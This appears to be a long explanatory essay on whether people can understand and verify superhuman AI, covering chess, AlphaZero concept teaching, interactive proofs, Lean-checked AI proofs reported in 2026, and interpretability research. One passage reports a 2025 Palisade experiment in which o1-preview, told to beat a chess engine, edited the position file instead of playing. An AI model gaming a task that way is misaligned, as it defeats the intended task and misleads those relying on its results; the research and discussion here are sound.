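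### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge found that he could not write realistic characters who were much more intelligent than he was. Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized this with an example from chess. Someone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could make that move himself, and would then be just as strong. So nobody can predict every move of a better player, though they can still be nearly certain who will win.

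Chess ratings show how certain. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. The best human players have ratings of around 2,850, and the best programs about 3,600. The two scales don't match exactly, but a gap of 750 points would give the program 98.7 points from 100 games. A spectator who barely knows the rules can forecast this score, while a world champion can't reliably forecast the program's next move.

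Such a forecast depends on knowing the stronger player's goal. A spectator who wrongly believed the program was playing to lose would predict the wrong result with equal confidence. People who rely on a superintelligence whose actions they cannot predict need very good grounds for their beliefs about its goals.

People can understand a result they did not predict, as they can with a pocket calculator. The commentators in Seoul did not foresee AlphaGo's move 37, but they later understood why it was good.

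### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Commentators on AlphaGo's games looked for ideas by hand and could most easily notice those close to their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero itself for chess concepts that people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four top grandmasters, including former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations. The network represents each position as long lists of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in one of the layers the researchers studied. They assumed that a weighted sum of these numbers could measure how strongly a position shows a concept, with a different set of weights for each concept. To find the weights, they looked for sets that scored AlphaZero's preferred line of play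 at least as high, at every step, as lines its search had rejected. Among these, they chose the set with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The program had therefore learned the ideas involved late in its training.

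This procedure produced many candidates, some of them already familiar to people or useful in only one position. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether AlphaZero could teach a concept to an earlier version of itself that chose the same move less than 20% of the time. They trained this student on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. When a concept transferred, the student needed only 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken it 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of training by self-play.

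The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between people, and recorded the network's numbers for each position. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates.

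The grandmasters first tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried further puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's choice more often than before, and their comments indicated that they understood its plans. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, concepts like this often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from the principles people learn. They suggest that AlphaZero never developed human players' fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions.

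This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn something a machine discovered by itself. But the experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The filter for teachability also removed any concept that AlphaZero could not teach to an earlier version of itself, so the grandmasters never saw such concepts. The experiment therefore could not have found an idea that no one can learn, and it provides no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The 97.6% figure does not measure how much they could not acquire, because the filter discarded known and useless candidates along with any difficult ones.

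The method may also miss concepts that do not correspond to a simple weighted sum. The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone putting the ideas into words. They could apply what they had learned to new positions, which is an important part of understanding, but a player can choose the right move without being able to explain it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Chess players can test a new idea by playing it. In mathematics, people can often check a result directly, even when it was extremely difficult to find. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found a way to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers, but a laptop can check theirs almost instantly.

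Computer scientists call the colouring a certificate. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. A "no" can be much harder to check. Heule and his colleagues also proved that no suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and their proof took up 200 terabytes. As with a chess tablebase, computers have verified the answer, but nobody has found an explanation that a person could understand.

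A short conversation can sometimes convince someone of a claim that no short certificate could prove. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right about half the time. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so if she is right every time, he is convinced that the balls differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

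Computer scientists have studied such interactive proofs since the 1980s. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins many kinds of game, provided the game can't go on too long. Shamir showed that a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a checker with an ordinary computer of the answer to any problem in this class, with only a tiny chance of getting her to accept a wrong answer.

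The method turns the question into a claim about a sum that is far too long for the checker to add up. The prover sends her a short formula that is supposed to give the totals of the two halves, and she checks that they add up to the total he claimed. Then she puts a random number into the formula and asks him to prove the result, which is a claim about another sum half as long. After 100 rounds, a sum with 2^100 terms has shrunk to a single term that she can work out herself. If the prover lied about the total, he must send a false formula to match it. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few numbers, so her random choice almost always leaves him with another false claim to prove, and she catches the lie when his last claim doesn't match the term she works out.

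A superintelligence could in theory use such a conversation to convince people that it had a winning strategy without teaching them anything useful about it. People can therefore use this method to check claims far beyond their understanding. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computation, and the checker needs an exact statement of the question.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians increasingly check difficult proofs with Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier steps or from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The kernel applies fixed rules and involves no AI, so mathematicians do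 not have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless definition counted every odd number as prime, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Experts therefore have to confirm that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that a paper released with it contains the same argument, and it may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

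People can check a proof without understanding it. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Neal McBurnett, who follows AI mathematics closely, describes downloading all the Lean proofs from a large OpenAI release and confirming that they were internally consistent. He says he understood none of them.

### The mathematics of 2026

One of the year's first major results concerned the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the distribution of prime numbers depends on the zeros of a certain function, meaning the inputs at which it equals 0. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and R. Furman used Anthropic's model Claude to prove that slightly more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros do. The previous record was slightly more than five-twelfths.

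At least in this case, specialists could understand and improve the AI's result within weeks. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof based on older papers by human mathematicians, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites another new proof, from September, and a paper from October that raises the proportion to 67.35%.

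On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and that the proof uses an outside force to stir the fluid, which the official problem allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be unhurried.

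A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the theorem, but people who read the paper to understand the theorem may be following a different argument from the one the computer checked.

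In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts the number of results at 377. One manuscript was a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced its argument to half a page. If he is right, the proof was hard to read mostly because of how the machine wrote it. Experts have not studied most of the other manuscripts as closely.

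OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, to any number of dimensions. Another would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain problems grows exponentially with their size. If the disproof holds up, some problems are easier than most researchers had assumed. OpenAI published these two results so that experts could start to work out what they mean.

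The third result is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a consistent mathematical foundation. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to examine it, and in November they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code state and prove the right theorem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, however, that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The physicist Edward Witten said that the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, the AI did a great deal of skilled work that people could have done themselves. The AI did not solve the second half of the problem, where Witten sees no earlier work to build on.

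### Can anyone understand the Riemann proof?

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved the following day, because its rules require publication and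 at least two years of scrutiny.

So within a day, people had excellent reason to believe a theorem that none of them could explain. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Radziwiłł complained that the proof did nothing to answer the question "why?", and Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

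Alpöge did understand part of what had happened. In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. Near the end, Claude outpaced him. The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links to study primes up to size X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, though he added, "what else could it be?" The idea surprised him at first but soon seemed natural, much as move 37 did to Go players. The mathematician Kit Yates makes the same comparison in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

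Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof, 99.6% shorter than the original. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary. The team also published a version that was easier to read, which was about four times as long as the compact one.

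Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very large number but can't be very large themselves. For example, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 can only be 0. Others have written out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language, in versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the end of November. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need about eight months of working days to read the longer one.

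*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single estimate. The estimate puts an upper limit on the average of a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If even one zero lay off Riemann's line, the average would sometimes exceed this limit, so proving the estimate proves the hypothesis. The paper does not prove the hardest part of the estimate. A specialist can now understand why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but must still rely on the Lean proof, or on one of the long unreviewed accounts, for the estimate itself.

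It is too early to say how much insight the proof contains, and mathematicians disagree about it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador) to brute-force chess, and says the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Weeks earlier, Terence Tao had said the problem was beyond current AI. The Fields medallist James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. If Zador is right, the proof combined existing kinds of mathematics, and people should be able to learn it piece by piece. Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests that at least one piece was a real idea, though he could state it in a sentence.

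Difficult proofs often become shorter as people understand them better. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, not quite complete, that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. But some proofs stay long. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly 2,000 cases. Later mathematicians reduced the number to 633, but half a century later there is still no accepted proof that a person could check by hand. The length of the first proof is therefore a poor guide to whether a short explanation exists, and the Riemann proof may or may not have one.

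### Exact rules

All of these cases come from fields with exact rules. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a simple program can compute the result of each move and determine who has won. A Lean kernel can check proofs about primes or fluids without any built-in knowledge of either. The rules also limit how strange a discovery can be, which is why Manheim used chess as his example of a bounded superintelligence.

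Few practical questions have such rules. No one can define a safe drug in terms that a kernel could check, so doctors test drugs on patients, sometimes for years, and still miss rare harms. Even in mathematics, the physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof first had to decide whether the Lean code expressed what they meant by the theory's existence. For a claim such as "this policy will make the country richer", people might never agree on a statement precise enough to prove.

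Gwern points out that even chess is only an abstraction. A real game is played on a particular board or computer, and a superintelligence might win by making a few odd moves that trigger a fault in the software. A crude version of this happened in 2025, when the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o1-preview model to defeat a much stronger chess program and the model sometimes edited the file that recorded the position. People who read the log could see at once what it had done, but studying chess would not have prepared them for it, because editing a file is not a chess move.

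Games and mathematics provide quick, reliable feedback, which lets people check a machine's work and also helps the machine become superhuman by learning from millions of attempts. This may be why such clear superhuman results came first in these fields. A system that planned a country's economy would get feedback slowly, and it would often be unclear whether the plan or something else had caused the outcome. That would make it harder for the system to learn and for its supervisors to tell a brilliant plan from a bad one.

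## How far the inner workings of AI systems can be understood

When people cannot check a machine's answer, such as a plan for a country's economy, they may still learn something from how the machine arrived at it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but in some 2026 models this text has become a less reliable guide to what produced the answer. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers inside the models. These numbers are hard to understand even though a model's developers can read, copy or change any of them.

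### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, distinguish between the code that trains a network and the network that results. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. The code sets out the network's layout, a measure of its errors, and a rule for adjusting each stored number, or weight, to reduce those errors, all of which students learn in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can look at them and say how it tells a cat from a dog. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

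Lillicrap and Kording think this is because most of what a network learns comes from the world, which is complicated. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves a lot of room for improvement. Everyday knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could work these facts out from a general principle.

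A system can be hard to understand even if it has a short description. AlphaZero's weights, like a chess tablebase, can be generated by a fairly short program, but running that program doesn't help anyone see why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. People need a description they can use without repeating the computation, and a short program doesn't guarantee that such a description exists.

Understanding how an AI system is built is different from understanding what it learns. Chollet may therefore be right that no further principle of thought remains to be found, and people may still be unable to understand what a superintelligent system built on the known principles has learned. Legg's theorem gives a reason to expect very general predictors to be complicated.

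Lillicrap and Kording consider whether a brain could be described as compactly as a gas, whose temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions even though no one can track every molecule. They doubt it, because gas molecules are interchangeable, while each brain cell may have its own role and a history going back to birth. But they allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, which is the goal of much interpretability research.

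### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known network that researchers understand almost completely does only one kind of sum. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Clocks add hours the same way, with 12 in place of 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on such sums without giving them a method, then examined what the networks had learned.

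The networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle. They represent a number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. To add b, they combine the sines and cosines of the two angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then gets a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With one value of k, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. The networks therefore use several values of k and add up the scores. Each value brings different wrong answers close to 1, and only the right answer scores 1 every time.

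Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the computation. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the values of k that the network relied on, but not when they removed the others. They also tracked how the method developed during training. Its parts grew gradually all along, although the general method seemed to appear suddenly, long after the networks had memorised the sums in their training data.

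Researchers have found that some neural networks use rotations to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the method a "completely understandable algorithm", and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes finding it in a recurrent network too. But other training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that a full theory of how transformers do these sums is still lacking. Mathematicians also already knew how to do such sums with rotations, an advantage that researchers might not have when studying a superintelligence.

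### Features, graphs and interventions

In a language model, a single neuron, the basic unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a model has only two neurons and represents three concepts by the activity levels (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so watching it alone reveals little. Someone who knows the three directions can still tell which concept is present, as long as two rarely occur together.

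To find such directions, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse dictionary. It tries to rebuild each list of activity levels x from a small number of features, each with its own direction d:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f is the strength of a feature. The training penalises both errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

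In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million more readable features replaced many of its neurons. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, one prompt at a time. They drew the features as points and the contributions as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph, then removed the weak arrows and grouped features with similar meanings.

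In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Because the graph described only the copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A similar experiment showed the model planning a rhyme. It had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed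 "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

These examples are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even when the model was doing something fairly simple. That estimate of a quarter applies to one set of tools and one model, so it does not measure how much of a model people could ever understand.

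### Words that the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that converts a language model's internal activity at any point into a ranked list of words from its vocabulary that the activity tends to make the model say. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the activity at each layer would affect what the model says later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts.

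One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens produced the word "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in two larger models. When a model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose in turn to the top of the lens's list.

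The patterns the lens picks out account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. According to Anthropic, a model still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using these patterns, but it lost its higher-order abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on a publicly available model, so others can check at least some of this work.

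The remaining 90% may still be understandable to humans. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping number patterns did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model was using information that anyone can understand, in a form that the lens did not detect. Some of the same researchers had already found that the way a model represents its position in a line partly resembles cells in mouse brains that track the animal's location.

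The lens also can't name an idea that no person has had. Its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so even "prompt injection" comes out as two words, and a list of words doesn't show how the ideas relate. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they contain noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something the researchers failed to recognise. A concept that people lack would probably also produce a list that they couldn't interpret.

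### Will better systems be easier to read?

In 2019 Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, suggested that networks would become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become crisper. He expected them to become harder to interpret again once they surpassed human ability and acquired concepts people lack. Optimists about superintelligence hope the first trend will continue. If a system's concepts and ours both closely follow the structure of the world, they should match.

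*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The paper compares training data to those shadows.

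They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Take a network that learns which observations tend to occur together. It does best if the similarity it assigns to two observations, a and b, equals

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. This is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures would occur together at the same rates as the matching descriptions. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would then arrive at the same similarities. In reality, captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and no picture clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech".

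Huh and colleagues measured convergence between vision and language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its neighbours, the other pictures that a vision model treats as most similar, and did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. If each item has ten neighbours among a thousand, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the models agree more than chance would predict, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

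Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce higher scores by chance, and deeper networks have more chances of a high score because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only the similarity beyond what the mismatched pairs produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also concludes that networks share relations among items more than exact distances.

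Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the shuffling correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. Koepke and colleagues found that the share of common neighbours collapses in larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to the test itself, because the ten nearest pictures are closer together in a larger collection and the test then requires finer distinctions.

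Some of the similarity between AI models may not reflect anything about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, resemble one another more on a common measure than trained networks do. Trained language models were also very similar before they settled on an answer (0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1) but much less similar afterwards (0.274). In a comparison of four models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architecture predicted its similarity to others better than its maker or training data did. Three of the four models reliably grouped associated ideas, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms, which suggests that the models share the statistics of text more than a deeper picture of reality.

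Even if all networks represented the world in the same way, that representation could have far too many parts for anyone to understand. Agreement would still help, because what researchers learned about one network would apply to the next. Most large models learn from human writing, which could make them agree with one another and with us. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also tend to build systems that resemble people, and that special-purpose systems may find useful shortcuts that don't resemble any general picture of the world.

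A few results support the idea that more capable models have cleaner concepts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same internal features for different languages more often than a smaller model did, and that it reused its features for addition in contexts that did not look like arithmetic. Word exchanges also succeeded more often in the two models larger than Claude Haiku 4.5, although the method may suit those models better. The evidence that concepts grow more numerous is just as strong, since even 30 million features reproduced a small commercial model imperfectly.

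Neither set of results tests Olah's second prediction well, because these models learned mostly from people and researchers examined them mainly on things people already understand. AlphaZero is a better test, since it learned without human games and became far better than human players. In one experiment, grandmasters were able to learn some of its concepts, but the researchers had excluded any that AlphaZero could not teach to an earlier version of itself.

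### How much is enough

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of how these systems work is realistic. Nanda, whose work on addition came closest to such an account, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he and his colleagues announced that they had largely shifted from full reverse-engineering to methods that help with particular safety problems.

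Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim a few days later. He and others had recently trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. These models did simple tasks with circuits small enough for people to understand, but they needed far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. Their work suggests that people might understand networks better if developers built them to be understood, but companies competing for the best performance may not want to use the extra computing power.

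Part of the disagreement is over what would count as a complete account. An account that reproduced everything a language model does would have to include all the model's facts, and would be about as long as the model. No one could hold all of that in mind, any more than they could memorise an encyclopaedia. A more modest aim is to be able to explain any particular answer when it matters, much as a reader can look up any encyclopaedia article and understand it without having read the others. Present methods fall well short of this aim for language models, but no results so far rule it out.

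Lillicrap and Kording consider two less hopeful possibilities. One is that no mind can meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task, in which case someone might one day prove that such understanding is impossible. The other is that a superhuman AI could understand such a network but people can't.

### When an AI does the interpreting

A person who labelled one feature a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 250 working years to label 30 million. Researchers therefore use AI systems to write many of the labels. They are also automating the analysis of graphs, a step that *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes as a bottleneck. The paper's method is to give a model many variations of a prompt and group the features that respond alike. On two questions about capital cities, the selected features carried on average a little over half of the prompt's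 influence on the answer.

Other tools use a language model to describe another model's internal activity in full sentences. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they are also more likely to be invented. A reader who has only a fluent description may not notice that it is false.

Whether an AI assistant's explanation of a model gives people understanding depends on what they can do with it. Suppose the assistant reports that a model answers questions about how many legs an animal has by first identifying the animal. A researcher who understands this can predict that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change the answer from 8 to 6, and that replacing it with "dog" will change the answer to 4. She can then make the replacements herself. If her predictions keep succeeding on new examples, she has good evidence for the explanation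 even if she doesn't trust the assistant, and she can apply it without asking the assistant again.

The same standard applies to a concept that has no human name. An AI assistant might collect hundreds of examples of molecules that activate some feature in a chemistry model, invent a word for what they have in common, and teach the concept to chemists. The chemists would have learned it if they could pick out new examples and explain why they belonged. If they still couldn't do this after years of good teaching, the assistant might be able to use the concept to find drugs that work, but the chemists would not understand it.

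## Fast capability growth

Good teaching can take years, so it helps only people who have that much time. Even if people could eventually understand everything a superintelligent system discovered, they might fall further behind each year because the system might produce results faster than anyone could learn them. The speed of AI progress therefore matters even if Deutsch is right that people can understand any subject.

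### Five centuries in twenty years

People discussing Manheim's question disagreed about whether a person from the sixteenth century could learn how a nuclear bomb works. One thought they could with textbooks that explained each concept in turn, but not from a day's visit to a nuclear facility. Another objected that the average person then was illiterate and superstitious and could perhaps add and subtract single digits. Someone replied that this could be tested by finding a similar person today, preferably from an isolated community, and paying for their education up to university level.

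Schools already do something similar. A girl who starts school at five, unable to read, can have a doctorate in physics at 25. In those 20 years she learns the main results of about five centuries of physics, roughly 25 times as fast as physicists discovered them.

Suppose a student can learn 25 years' worth of progress in physics each year, measured at the historical pace. If an AI system advances physics at ten times that pace, she can follow it with time to spare. If it works at 100 times the historical pace, she falls another 75 years behind each year. After ten years she is 750 years behind, although no single result was too hard for her.

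An absorption rate of 25 is probably too high. Physics courses leave out most of what physicists have found, and generations of teachers worked out how to present the rest. Someone would have to select and present the new results in the same way, though a superintelligent system might be a better teacher than any person, if it was willing to teach.

Learning also takes more than reading explanations. Sotala reviews research showing that expertise requires practice with good feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters get such feedback, but parole officers and stockbrokers get much less, and experienced people in fields like theirs may do little better than novices. People would therefore learn a machine's discoveries more slowly in fields such as economic policy, where feedback is slow.

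People can divide the work of understanding new results, but only to a limited extent. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each one, one person would need about 29 years to understand them all, and 29 people would need a year. If a batch of that size came out every month, keeping up would take about 350 full-time mathematicians. If the volume then doubled every year, it would take about 350,000 after ten years, probably more than the world has. Dividing the work also works badly when each result depends on the one before, because anyone who wants to understand the last result must first understand all the earlier ones.

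The volume of results could grow even if AI systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold yearly drop, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many people could then afford to produce a batch of manuscripts like OpenAI's.

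Fast capability growth also makes the systems harder to understand. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024, plans its rhymes. If new generations arrived every month, such research would be about obsolete systems by the time it was published, though some findings might still apply to their successors.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

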